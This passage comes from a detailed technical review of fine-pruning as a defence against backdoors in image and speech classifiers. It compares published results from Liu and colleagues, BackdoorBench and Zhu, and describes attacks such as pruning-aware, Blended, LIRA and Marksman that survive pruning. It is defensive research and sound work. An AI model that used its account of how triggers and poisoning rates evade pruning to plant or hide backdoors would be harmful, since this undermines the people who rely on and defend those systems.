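| Signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never left a higher attack success rate than fine-tuning alone, and in the speech network it left a far lower one. Against the original attacks, most of the reduction came from pruning, which alone lowered attack success to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning then lowered the speech figure to 2% and the sign figure to about 29%. It also restored almost all the clean accuracy that the speech network had lost to pruning, and raised the sign network's clean accuracy above its level before pruning.

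The traffic-sign network's results fit the explanation. Fine-tuning alone reduced the original backdoor's success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%, but it reduced that of the backdoor in shared channels from 89.9% to 41.9%.

The speech results don't fit the idea that shared channels make a backdoor easier to fine-tune away. If they did, fine-tuning would have worked better against the pruning-aware attack than against the original, but it worked slightly worse, leaving a backdoor success rate of 52.0% instead of 43.5%. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attack. This is true for faces and roughly true for signs, but in the speech network fine-tuning left the success rate at 52.0%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 0%.

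They also write that the pruning step removes only idle channels from a pruning-aware network. If so, pruning should have made little difference to the speech result. A possible explanation is that it removed more than the idle channels. Pruning continues until clean accuracy falls, which can't happen until it reaches channels that clean inputs use. In this network, the backdoor uses the same channels. Pruning a few of them might have weakened the backdoor enough for fine-tuning to remove it.

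### The choice of defence as a game

Since fine-tuning alone does well in some rows of the table, a defender might wonder whether to bother with pruning. Liu and colleagues answer by treating the choice as a game between attacker and defender. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, and the attacker's is the same number with the sign reversed. When the defender of the speech network fine-tunes and the attacker uses the original attack, for instance, the defender's utility is

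0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555.

The other three entries follow in the same way:

| Defender's choice (speech network) | Original attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning scores better in both columns of the matrix, so the defender should choose it whatever the attack. The matrix doesn't include pruning alone, but the earlier figures allow a rough estimate of its scores. Against the original attack, it would score about 0.95 − 0.13 = 0.82, which is higher than fine-tuning. Against the pruning-aware attack, the network with 13% attack success had lost 55 points of accuracy, so it would score only about 0.3.

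Liu and colleagues add that an attacker who expects fine-tuning does best with the original attack. This does not hold in their speech results, where a defender who fine-tunes scores 0.555 against the original attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one, and a lower score is better for the attacker. It does hold for the sign network, where fine-tuning scores −0.064 against the original attack and 0.453 against the pruning-aware one. Fine-pruning the sign network scores 0.585 and 0.508, so it is again the better choice against both attacks.

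In the matrix for faces, pruning adds no benefit over fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning scores 0.978 against both attacks, while fine-pruning scores 0.978 and 0.977. The claim that the defender should always choose fine-pruning therefore depends on the results for the speech and sign networks, and on the assumption that the attacker has only these two attacks.

### Reading the traffic-sign result

An attack success rate of 28.8% after the defence seems high next to the zeros for faces. Liu and colleagues point out that the attack is untargeted, which makes the defender's job harder. Turning the figure back into ordinary accuracy makes it easier to judge. Rearranging the untargeted formula for the fine-pruned network gives

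accuracy on triggered signs = 0.873 × (1 − 0.288) ≈ 0.62.

The fine-pruned network classified about 62% of stickered signs correctly, compared with about 0.8% before the defence (0.849 × (1 − 0.991)) and about 7% after fine-tuning alone. Random guessing among the three classes would get about 33% right, so the fine-pruned network was clearly recognising many of the signs despite the sticker.

The fine-pruned network's accuracy on stickered signs was 62%, still below normal. In *BadNets*, the network trained without a backdoor lost only about 9% of its accuracy when signs had the sticker, and the largest drop was on speed-limit signs (from 88.3% to 72.6%). With the same proportional loss, the fine-pruned network would have scored about 80%.

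About 9 points of the 28.8% would be there without any backdoor, so the explanation that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against covers only part of that figure. The remaining 20 points or so suggest that some of the backdoor survived, although this compares networks that different teams trained in separate experiments.

This conversion isn't possible for faces and speech, because Liu and colleagues report how often a triggered input was classified as the attacker's target but not how often it was classified correctly. The fine-pruned face network never mistook a person in the sunglasses for the target, but it may still have mistaken them for somebody else.

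### The face backdoor that fine-tuning removed

Fine-tuning alone cut the success rate of the original face backdoor from 100% to 0% with no loss of clean accuracy. This is surprising because Liu and colleagues had argued that fine-tuning leaves dormant backdoor channels unchanged, and the face network was where they displayed such channels. They say only that fine-tuning "does not always work". The result also differs from an earlier finding they mention, in which Chen and colleagues tried limited retraining on held-out clean data as a countermeasure and judged it ineffective.

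One possible reason is the share of training data that was poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of backdoor at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Fine-tuning worked when the rate was 10% or more, and for one of the attacks at 5%. At lower rates it generally failed. With a simple patch trigger at 1%, for example, fine-tuning left attack success at 99.8% and lowered clean accuracy by more than two points.

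Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the features that reach the classifier. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed a cluster separate from genuine images of the target class, so retraining could stop the classifier from assigning that cluster to the target. At 1% the two groups overlapped, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't move the features enough to separate them.

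It's unclear whether this fits the face network, because Liu and colleagues pasted sunglasses onto 180 people but don't say how many photographs of each person they used. If they used one each, they poisoned 180 images, or 0.2% of the training data, and fine-tuning should fail at that rate. If they used all 90 of each, they poisoned 16,200 images, or about 12%, and fine-tuning should succeed.

The sign network is a problem for this explanation. Half of its training images carried the trigger, a higher rate than any Min and colleagues tried, and fine-tuning still left attack success at 92.1%. But the attacks also differ in other ways. The sign attack gave its poisoned images random wrong labels, whereas all the backdoors in the CIFAR-10 study targeted a single class.

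The type of trigger may also matter. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which the defender fine-tuned on all the available clean data, to rule out a data shortage as the cause of failure. Most of the backdoors survived, except the simple patch attack from *BadNets*. Sunglasses pasted onto a face and a Post-it note on a sign are both patches of a sort, so trigger type may not explain the difference between those two cases. The learning rate may matter too, but Liu and colleagues don't report theirs. When Min and colleagues raised it at low poisoning rates, fine-tuning did only slightly better, against one of the four attacks, and clean accuracy fell too far.

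The cause remains unclear, but the face experiment can't show that fine-tuning needs pruning first, because fine-tuning alone left nothing for pruning to improve.

Fine-pruning later did much worse against the same trigger. In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020), a group that included all three inventors of fine-pruning, ran it again on a face network with a sunglasses backdoor. They report that attack success fell from 99.98% to 30.12% and clean accuracy from 97.89% to 91.40%. They used a different network design, network in network, and had nine clean images per person for the defence, about 11,500 in all. Liu and colleagues don't state how much clean data they fine-tuned on in 2018, but the user in their scenario owns the training set, so it may have been ten times as much.

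Veldanda and colleagues also trained two face networks with three triggers each: lipstick, highlighted eyebrows and the sunglasses. In the first network, all three triggers led to the same person, and the sunglasses still had a success rate of 68.3% after fine-pruning. In the second, each trigger led to a different person, and fine-pruning reduced the sunglasses' success rate to 0%. The sunglasses, face dataset and network design were the same throughout, so whether the success rate after fine-pruning was 0%, 30% or 68% must depend on how each network had learned its backdoor.

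Retraining without pruning did about as well as fine-pruning on the network whose only trigger was the sunglasses. Veldanda and colleagues retrained it at a high learning rate on clean images, some with random noise added. Attack success was 35.2%, five points higher than with fine-pruning, but clean accuracy was 94.2%, almost three points higher. They were proposing this retraining as the first stage of a rival defence, so they had an interest in the comparison, although they write that they did their best to tune the older methods. They dropped the pruning stage because clean and triggered inputs shared channels in several of their networks.

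### An accuracy loss of 0.2% or 0.4%

Liu and colleagues give two different figures in their 2018 paper for how much fine-pruning reduces accuracy. In the abstract, they write that it reduced attack success to 0% in some cases "with only a 0.4% drop in accuracy", but in the body they put the worst-case drop at 0.2%.

The second figure matches the results table. Comparing each network before and after fine-pruning, clean accuracy changes as follows, in percentage points:

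| Network | Original attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Speech | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Signs | +2.4 | +5.4 |

The largest loss in any single network is 0.2 points, and it occurs in both speech networks. The speech results give the abstract's 0.4-point loss only when compared across the two attacks. The speech network with the original backdoor had 99.0% clean accuracy before any defence, and the one with the pruning-aware backdoor had 98.6% after fine-pruning, which also reduced attack success to 0%, as in the abstract. The 0.4 probably comes from this comparison. If so, it includes the 0.2 points lost to the pruning-aware attack itself, before any defence.

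Neither figure is large enough to mean much on a test set of 1,684 recordings. A difference of 0.2 points is about three recordings, and 0.4 points is about seven. The usual standard error for an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is

√(0.988 × 0.012 ÷ 1684) ≈ 0.0027,

or 0.27 points. Because the same recordings served before and after the defence, the uncertainty in the change may be smaller than this. But three recordings are still too few to tell a cost of 0.2 points from no cost at all.

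### Why the sign network improved

The traffic-sign network's accuracy gains are too large to be explained by a handful of test images. Fine-pruning raised its clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3% with the original backdoor and from 82.0% to 87.4% with the pruning-aware one. Fine-tuning alone reached 85.7% and 87.2%, respectively, so nearly all of the improvement in the pruning-aware case came from the extra training. With the original backdoor, the fine-pruned network was 1.6 points more accurate than the one that was only fine-tuned.

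Fine-pruning removed the backdoor and improved the sign network's accuracy, partly because that accuracy was low to begin with. Half of the network's training images had wrong labels, and its accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 90.0% for the honestly trained network in *BadNets*. Further training on clean data can raise the accuracy of any network that hasn't yet reached its best, with or without a backdoor. Even after fine-pruning, both sign networks were more than 2.5 points below the honestly trained one.

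It is hard to determine from these experiments how much accuracy fine-pruning loses, because Liu and colleagues compare each network only with its own earlier state. The measured change therefore combines any harm from pruning with any benefit from extra training. To separate the two, they would have needed to fine-prune an honestly trained network as well. The face network's accuracy, unchanged at 97.8%, could reflect a small loss offset by a small gain.

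### Single runs and other limits

Liu and colleagues give one number for each combination of network, attack and defence. They report no repeated runs or measure of spread, so readers can't tell how much the results would change with another random seed.

Xu and colleagues later tested how well a defence's effect on the clean accuracy of never-poisoned networks predicts its effect on another such network that differs only in its random seed. For four defences, including fine-pruning, the prediction was off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. Those were CIFAR-10 networks, but if the speech network varies by a similar amount, a loss of 0.2 points in one run could easily be a gain in the next.

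The larger differences in attack success are unlikely to be due to chance alone. On the original speech backdoor, attack success was 2.0% after fine-pruning and 43.5% after fine-tuning; on the original sign backdoor, it was 28.8% and 92.1%. These two comparisons are the paper's best evidence that pruning adds something to fine-tuning. Fine-pruning's advantage on the pruning-aware sign network, 36.6% against 41.9%, is small enough that a second run might reverse it.

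Much of the evidence comes from the small speech experiment, including the published utility matrix, the worst case for clean accuracy and one of the two clear wins over fine-tuning. That experiment used 3,000 training recordings of ten words, and its backdoor worked only 77% of the time before any defense. The traffic-sign network had more data and a much stronger backdoor, and a substantial part of the attack still worked after fine-pruning.

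Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks that use ReLU, and they say they can't be sure the defence would work on other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common for language. They also offer no guarantee against cleverer attackers. Even so, they conclude that the method "effectively nullifies" backdoors. Their results support that conclusion for the two targeted attacks, on the networks they tested, but not for the traffic signs.

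## Fine-pruning in the BackdoorBench comparison

The inventors of fine-pruning tested it on three networks they had trained themselves. BackdoorBench tests it and other defences against a standard set of attacks, under the same rules. Wu and colleagues publish the benchmark's code, its trained networks and an online leaderboard with the result for each combination of attack and defence.

The 2024 version uses four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has as many small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. GTSRB has about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. Wu and colleagues train four architectures on these datasets: three convolutional networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts each image into patches and processes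 them as a sequence.

BackdoorBench tests 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, and reports 11,492 attack-defence pairs. A complete grid would have 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360, so about a quarter of the combinations are missing, presumably because some attacks and defences don't work in every setting. The later journal version by Wu and colleagues gives the same total.

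The next two subsections use older results for each attack, from the benchmark's first version. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the full CIFAR-10 tables for eight attacks, nine defences and five architectures. Fine-pruning gets the benchmark's usual 5% of the training set as clean data, and pruning may lower accuracy by up to 10% of its starting value, so a network that starts at 93% may drop to about 84%. Wu and colleagues took settings from the original papers where they could, and otherwise looked for values that roughly reproduced the published results. They kept these settings throughout rather than tuning them for each pairing of attack and defence.

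### Results on CIFAR-10

The eight attacks differ mainly in their triggers. In this benchmark, BadNets puts a 3 × 3 pixel white square in the bottom right corner. Blended mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. LF adds a smooth pattern, and SSBA hides a short code in the image through pixel changes that differ from image to image.

The label-consistent attack and SIG poison only images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. SIG's trigger is a wave pattern. The attacker also controls the training in Input-aware and WaNet. Input-aware generates a new trigger for each image, while WaNet slightly warps the image.

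The table gives the results of fine-pruning for PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 10%. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after | Robust accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 → 91.3 | 95.0 → 57.1 | 41.6 |
| Blended | 93.5 → 93.2 | 99.9 → 99.3 | 0.7 |
| Label-consistent | 84.6 → 89.5 | 99.9 → 0.4 | 13.3 |
| SIG | 84.5 → 89.1 | 98.3 → 26.2 | 20.6 |
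| LF | 93.2 → 92.9 | 99.3 → 99.0 | 1.0 |
| SSBA | 92.9 → 92.5 | 97.9 → 83.5 | 15.4 |
| Input-aware | 90.7 → 91.7 | 98.3 → 0.0 | 44.5 |
| WaNet | 91.3 → 91.5 | 89.7 → 1.1 | 69.7 |

In this comparison, fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. But it brought attack success below 5% in only three of the eight networks, and it hardly affected the Blended and LF attacks.

Fine-tuning alone did better on average, leaving a mean attack success rate of 35%, compared with 46% for fine-pruning. The widest gap was on BadNets, where fine-tuning left 1.5% and fine-pruning 57.1%. Fine-pruning did better on the label-consistent attack, Input-aware and WaNet. In the 2018 experiments, fine-pruning never left a higher attack success rate than fine-tuning alone.

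Even fine-pruning's successes look weaker when judged by robust accuracy, the share of triggered images classified correctly. After fine-pruning, the network with the label-consistent backdoor put only 0.4% of triggered images in the attacker's class, but it classified just 13.3% correctly and put the other 86% in other wrong classes. An attacker who only wanted to cause mistakes would still succeed. Against the Input-aware attack, fine-tuning alone left a slightly higher attack success rate (1.7%) than fine-pruning, but the network then classified 90.5% of triggered images correctly, about twice as many as after fine-pruning.

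Researchers test defences most often against two attacks, BadNets and Blended. In the 2024 results, Wu and colleagues found that most defences do well against BadNets, while Blended resists most of them on all four datasets. They recommend Blended as a strong test although it dates from 2017. In the 2022 tables, Blended reached 56% attack success with only 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the training set. BadNets reached 1.2% at that rate, no more than chance errors would produce. Fine-pruning fails against Blended, as most methods do, but its poor result against BadNets at 10% poisoning is unusual.

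### Attack success at different poisoning rates

An attacker who poisons more images would normally expect a more robust backdoor. Wu and colleagues found that this holds only up to a point for fine-pruning, plain fine-tuning and two related methods. As the poisoning rate increases, attack success after the defence first rises and then, for some attacks, falls sharply. These are the 2022 figures for PreAct-ResNet18 after fine-pruning:

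| Attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.9 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 57.1 |
| Blended | 54.7 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Label-consistent | 4.5 | 10.4 | 80.1 | 96.7 | 0.4 |
| SIG | 37.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 26.2 |
| LF | 12.5 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| SSBA | 1.6 | 17.0 | 52.8 | 87.1 | 83.5 |
| Input-aware | 26.1 | 73.2 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 26.1 | 1.1 |

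The sharp fall between 5% and 10% occurs for four of the eight attacks. Blended and LF level off near 100%, SSBA dips slightly, and BadNets goes up. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because Wu and colleagues repeated the runs with five random seeds and found nearly the same curves, with little spread for most defences.

The rise on the left of the table is weak evidence about the defence, because several of the attacks barely worked at low poisoning rates even without it. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, for example, the label-consistent backdoor had a success rate of 4.7% before any defence and 4.5% after fine-pruning.

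Wu and colleagues explain the fall by how well the network already fits the clean data. At a moderate poisoning rate, it fits this data so well that further training on clean images barely changes the weights. At a high rate the fit is worse, so the same training changes the weights more and damages the backdoor. They checked this on the label-consistent attack. Before the defence, the network's accuracy on the clean images set aside for tuning was 99% at 5% poisoning and 92% at 10%. The average activations of its units also changed much more during tuning at 10% poisoning.

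Both measurements come from plain fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues extend the explanation to fine-pruning because the curves look alike, but the 2022 VGG-19 results suggest that it doesn't always apply. With the label-consistent attack at 10%, fine-tuning alone reduced attack success from 97.5% to 6.3%, as the explanation predicts, but fine-pruning left it at 96.9%.

The label-consistent attack is also an unusual case to generalise from. It poisons only images of the target class, and at a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 that means all 5,000 of the class's training images. The network therefore never trains on an ordinary picture of that class. If it gets about 94% of the other nine classes right and none of the tenth, its clean accuracy is 0.9 × 94% ≈ 84.6%, which matches the figure in the first table. The 92% on the tuning images fits too, since a network that had learned nine classes perfectly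 and the tenth hardly at all would score a little over 90%. So the poor fit probably reflects the missing class more than the high poisoning rate. The clean tuning data then supply that class, which would also explain why clean accuracy rose by about five points. SIG also poisons only the target class and starts from almost the same accuracy.

Networks attacked with the remaining two methods, Input-aware and WaNet, also had clean accuracy somewhat below the 93.65% that PreAct-ResNet18 reaches on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Training on clean data could therefore still improve them, but this room for improvement doesn't predict when the backdoor is removed. Fine-tuning raised the Input-aware network's accuracy to 93.1% at both poisoning rates, yet it removed the backdoor only at 10%. At 5%, the backdoor still worked 89.3% of the time. Min and colleagues also found that fine-tuning works better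 at high poisoning rates, and attributed this to how clearly triggered images separate from genuine images of the target class. The two explanations are compatible, but neither has been tested directly on fine-pruning.

### The defence effectiveness rating

Wu and colleagues have thousands of pairs to compare, so they rely on the effectiveness score described earlier, which combines the two measures. Zhu introduced this score in 2023 as the defence effectiveness rating (DER).

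Suppose a defence lowers attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%. The drops are 0.90 and 0.02, so

DER = (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.94.

Doing nothing scores 0.5, so only scores above that show an improvement. A defence that scores 0.6 can still leave attack success at 75%, down from 95%. Fine-pruning scores 0.502 against Blended in the first table, practically the same as leaving the network alone, and 0.69 against BadNets.

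An increase in accuracy or attack success counts as zero, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Without this rule, fine-pruning would score 1.02 on the label-consistent attack, because it removed nearly all the attack success and accuracy rose by 4.9 points. But the rule also hides the difference between a defence that strengthens the backdoor and one that has no effect on it. At 5% poisoning, attack success for SIG rose from 97.1% to 99.8% after fine-pruning, and the score is still 0.498.

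DER also ignores where the triggered images end up. The label-consistent network scores 0.997 even though it misclassifies six out of seven triggered images. In the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues added a second score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the drop in attack success with the gain in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy for this network rose from 0.1% to 13.3%, so on the second score it gets only

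(0.1325 − 0 + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.57.

### A second set of results

A year after the first tables, Zhu ran fine-pruning again as a baseline for a new defence. The dataset, network, poisoning rate and share of clean data were the same, and the other defences used BackdoorBench's default settings. Most of the networks also performed similarly before the defence. With Blended, for example, clean accuracy was 93.4% and attack success 97.7%, compared with 93.5% and 99.9% in 2022. The results after fine-pruning were very different. The table gives attack success in percent, with Zhu's results in the last three columns.

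| Attack | Fine-pruning, 2022 | Pruning alone, 2023 | Fine-tuning alone, 2023 | Fine-pruning, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 57.1 | 97.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Blended | 99.3 | 99.3 | 82.2 | 8.3 |
| Label-consistent | 0.4 | 99.7 | 10.8 | 78.7 |
| SIG | 26.2 | 78.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| LF | 99.0 | 99.8 | 93.9 | 21.3 |
| SSBA | 83.5 | 98.5 | 90.0 | 20.3 |
| Input-aware | 0.0 | 99.9 | 65.9 | 11.0 |
| WaNet | 1.1 | 99.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

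Fine-pruning left the Blended attack practically untouched in the 2022 tables but mostly removed it in Zhu's tests, while the label-consistent attack showed the opposite change. Over all ten attacks that Zhu tried, the average attack success rate was 21.7% after fine-pruning and 38.8% after fine-tuning alone. In the 2022 tables, fine-tuning alone did better. A wish to make the baseline look bad can't explain the differences, because fine-pruning mostly did better in Zhu's paper, which was promoting a competing method.

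The published settings don't explain the difference. BackdoorBench specifies its stopping rule loosely, so the two sets of runs may have pruned different numbers of channels.

The pruning-only column is the most surprising for readers of the 2018 paper, in which pruning alone provided most of the defense against the original attacks. Here, pruning lowered clean accuracy by between 9 and 12 points, and seven of the eight backdoors still worked at least 97% of the time. Evidently, these backdoors didn't depend on the least active channels.

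Even so, fine-tuning a pruned network worked far better than fine-tuning an unpruned one against Blended, LF, SSBA and Input-aware. A plausible reason is the one Wu and colleagues give for high poisoning rates. A network that has just lost ten points of accuracy no longer fits the clean data, so fine-tuning has to change its weights a lot. If that is right, pruning helped through general disruption of the network, and many other kinds of damage might have worked equally well. Against the label-consistent attack, however, pruning first made the outcome much worse.

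Fine-tuning also recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost in pruning. The largest remaining drop from the starting accuracy was 1.2 points, on an attack called Trojan, which isn't in the table.

### Other architectures and a larger dataset

In the 2022 tables, fine-pruning's results depend heavily on the architecture. On VGG-19 at 10% poisoning, all eight backdoors still had a success rate of at least 73% after fine-pruning. On MobileNetV3-Large, a compact network designed for phones, fine-pruning had no effect on BadNets but cut Blended's success rate from 98.8% to 1.5%, which it had failed to do on PreAct-ResNet18.

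Fine-pruning also sharply reduced the clean accuracy of some networks. With the WaNet backdoor, MobileNetV3-Large fell from 78.0% to 24.7% at a 10% poisoning rate, and from 79.3% to 25.7% at 5%. EfficientNet-B3, another compact design, fell from 71.7% to 25.3% and from 75.4% to 22.9%. In three of these four networks, the attack's success rate was below 8% even before fine-pruning, so there was no working backdoor to remove. Fine-tuning alone kept all four within about a point of their starting accuracy or improved it. A defender could detect the damage by measuring clean accuracy after fine-pruning. Wu and colleagues don't discuss these cases, and a fault in the code could have caused them as easily as the method itself.

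Clean accuracy was a more general problem on Tiny ImageNet. Zhu found that fine-pruning lowered it by 8.1 points on average over eight attacks, from 56.4% to 48.2%, while fine-tuning alone lowered it by 0.6 points. The amount of clean data may be part of the reason. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is 250 images per class, but on Tiny ImageNet it is only 25, which is not much for repairing a heavily pruned network. Fine-pruning had the better average DER (0.80 against 0.74) because it left a lower average attack success rate (21.0% against 41.8%), but a defender who needed the accuracy might well prefer fine-tuning alone.

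### Fine-pruning as a baseline

These discrepancies matter because many papers compare their methods with fine-pruning. It is the third most common baseline in the survey by Abad and colleagues, where a typical paper compares its method with five or six others. CIFAR-10 is by far the most common dataset in the survey. Over 73% of the defences were tested on it or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K.

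The usual comparison therefore uses a dataset on which fine-pruning reduces accuracy only slightly, so the larger loss that Zhu measured on Tiny ImageNet doesn't appear. Many papers wouldn't show it anyway, since fewer than half report clean accuracy. The choice of implementation matters as much as the dataset. A new defence that reduces the Blended attack's success rate to 20% on CIFAR-10 easily beats fine-pruning if the baseline is the 2022 result of 99.3%, but loses to it if the baseline is Zhu's 8.3%.

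Abad and colleagues left fine-pruning out of their own experiments, so their results can't settle which set of fine-pruning figures is more typical.

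## Backdoors that pruning quiet channels does not remove

In Zhu's CIFAR-10 tests, pruning alone lowered clean accuracy by about ten points and left most of the backdoors working almost perfectly, because it removed channels that the network needed and kept the ones that the backdoor used. Tests on other attacks, and on networks other than ordinary image classifiers, help explain how this can happen.

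### What the pruning order assumes

Pruning the least active channels first removes a backdoor at little cost if four assumptions hold:

- The backdoor has its own channels, separate from those the network uses for ordinary images.
- Those channels are quiet on clean data.
- They come early enough in the ranking for the defender to reach them before stopping.
- Clean accuracy doesn't depend on them.

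The defender uses only clean data to rank the channels and to decide when to stop pruning, so the backdoor fails only if the channels it depends on happen to be pruned before then.

The assumptions can fail separately. In the six-channel example, channel D was active on clean images, averaging 0.40, but zeroing it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. A backdoor in D would share the channel with ordinary images, but pruning would still remove it. Sharing a channel protects a backdoor when zeroing that channel would lower accuracy too much, as with F.

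A quiet backdoor channel can also survive pruning. If many other channels are even quieter and the network needs some of them, pruning those uses up the allowed accuracy loss before the backdoor channel is reached. This is more likely in a network with little spare capacity.

A plot of clean accuracy and attack success against the number of pruned channels shows whether attack success falls first, as the defence assumes, but not why. Finding out whether the backdoor uses the same channels as clean inputs requires comparing activations on clean and triggered inputs, as Gu and colleagues did for the sign recogniser. Most later studies that report a failure of pruning give only the accuracy figures and an explanation consistent with them.

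### Pruning curves for three attacks on image classifiers

Several papers proposing new attacks have tested them against pruning. LIRA, a 2021 attack, has an almost invisible trigger. In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues plotted pruning curves for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. For each dataset they tried one backdoor that sends every triggered image to the same class and another whose target depends on the image's true class.

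In all six plots, attack success never fell much further than clean accuracy. Unlike the 2018 curves, these had no stretch where the backdoor had failed and the network still worked. Either clean accuracy depended on the same channels as the backdoor, or the ranking mixed the channels each depended on so thoroughly that no stopping point could separate them. Doan and colleagues conclude that the backdoor cannot be removed without destroying the classifier, but the curves support this only for pruning in this order with no training afterwards.

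Marksman is a backdoor that lets the attacker choose any target class at the moment of the attack. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, reported that at every pruning level, attack success fell considerably less than accuracy on clean images. The channels that the backdoor depended on must therefore have come late in the pruning order.

This result is hard to dismiss as a side effect of a ruined network. When an attack has a single target class, a network that predicts that class for every image scores 100% on attack success. For Marksman, the researchers tried every wrong class as the target for each image, so the attack would succeed only 10% of the time on a ten-class network that always predicted the same class.

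The third attack gives each image its own faint trigger. *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of it with older attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and a VGG-16 trained to recognise 155 faces from the MS-Celeb-1M dataset. The table shows attack success in percent before pruning and with 30% of the neurons pruned. Some of the figures after pruning are approximate because the paper gives only the size of the drop.

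| Attack | ImageNet subset | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.7 → attack fails | 100.0 → attack fails |
| Blended | 98.3 → about 66 | 100.0 → about 17 |
| SIG | 77.7 → at most 70 | 74.4 → at most 70 |
| Sample-specific, average of three versions | 99.8 → about 95 | 100.0 → about 86 |

Pruning removed the BadNets backdoor, as "Fine-Pruning" would predict, and did so even earlier than in that paper's own networks. The Blended attack lost about a third of its success on one network and most of it on the other, so which channels hold a backdoor depends on the network and data as well as the trigger. The sample-specific attack lost the least, and its lowest success rate in any version was 91.1% on the ImageNet subset and 81.0% on faces.

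A backdoor that survives 30% pruning has not necessarily survived the defence, because a defender may be able to prune more channels before losing too much accuracy. The three original 2018 backdoors would also have survived 30% pruning, since they failed only after more than two-thirds of the channels had been removed. Wang and colleagues don't discuss clean accuracy at 30%, so their comparison shows that the new trigger survives more pruning than BadNets, but not that it survives as much as a defender could accept.

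*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors in 16 combinations of network, dataset and target still worked 44% to 100% of the time after pruning that lowered clean accuracy by no more than about five percentage points.

Both papers by Doan and colleagues call their test fine-pruning but describe only the pruning. Wang and colleagues mention the fine-tuning step when they introduce the defence, but don't say whether their figures at 30% include it. Papers that propose attacks often leave this unclear, yet fine-tuning can change the result greatly. In Zhu's tests, pruning alone had no effect on the Blended attack, but fine-pruning mostly removed it.

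### Backdoors with several target classes

One proposed reason for such failures is that the backdoor has more than one target class. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) studies backdoors that send triggered images to X different classes depending on their true class. If X is more than one, the network has to recognise what is in the image before it can give the attacker's answer. According to the paper, the network then processes triggered images so similarly to clean ones that it has no separate set of backdoor neurons to prune.

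The paper supports this with an observation from a different defence, which amplifies the network's batch-normalisation parameters and checks whether its predictions change. Predictions on triggered images stayed stable only when there was a single target class. With more target classes, they quickly became unstable, as predictions on clean images do.

However, pruning may still remove a backdoor that shares the channels used to recognise the object. The network has to detect the trigger, or it would give the attacker's answer for clean images too. If it detects the trigger in a few quiet channels, pruning those removes the backdoor, however many target classes there are.

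The backdoor in the 2018 speech network, for example, turned each digit into the next one, so it had ten target classes, but pruning alone cut its success rate from 77% to 13%. The LIRA results also suggest that the number of targets doesn't determine whether pruning works, because pruning failed on the single-target version too.

### A vision transformer with little room for pruning

A vision transformer has no last convolutional layer to prune, so researchers who adapt fine-pruning to transformers usually rank the hidden units of the small fully connected networks in its blocks. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a test on a 12-block transformer in which the defender ranked all the hidden units together by their activity on clean images.

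The stopping rule stopped pruning after 644 units, or 3.49% of the total, when clean accuracy had fallen from 78.88% to 74.36%. The 2018 networks could lose more than two-thirds of a layer with a similar drop in accuracy.

In this attack the backdoor has its own units, but those units are also active on clean inputs, so ranking units by activity doesn't put them first in line for pruning. Even quiet backdoor units might have survived, because only the quietest 3.49% of units could be pruned.

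Liu and colleagues pruned one late layer in 2018, while this test drew units from every block, so the results aren't exactly comparable. Removing a unit from an early block changes the input to all the later ones, so accuracy may fall sooner for that reason alone. Anyone who adapts the method to a transformer has to choose between pruning across the blocks, where accuracy may drop quickly, and pruning a single block that may not contain the backdoor.

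### Spiking networks

A spiking neural network communicates in brief pulses, called spikes, instead of continuous numbers. Each unit keeps a running total of its input, which leaks away over time. At time step τ the total is

H[τ] = β V[τ − 1] + X[τ],

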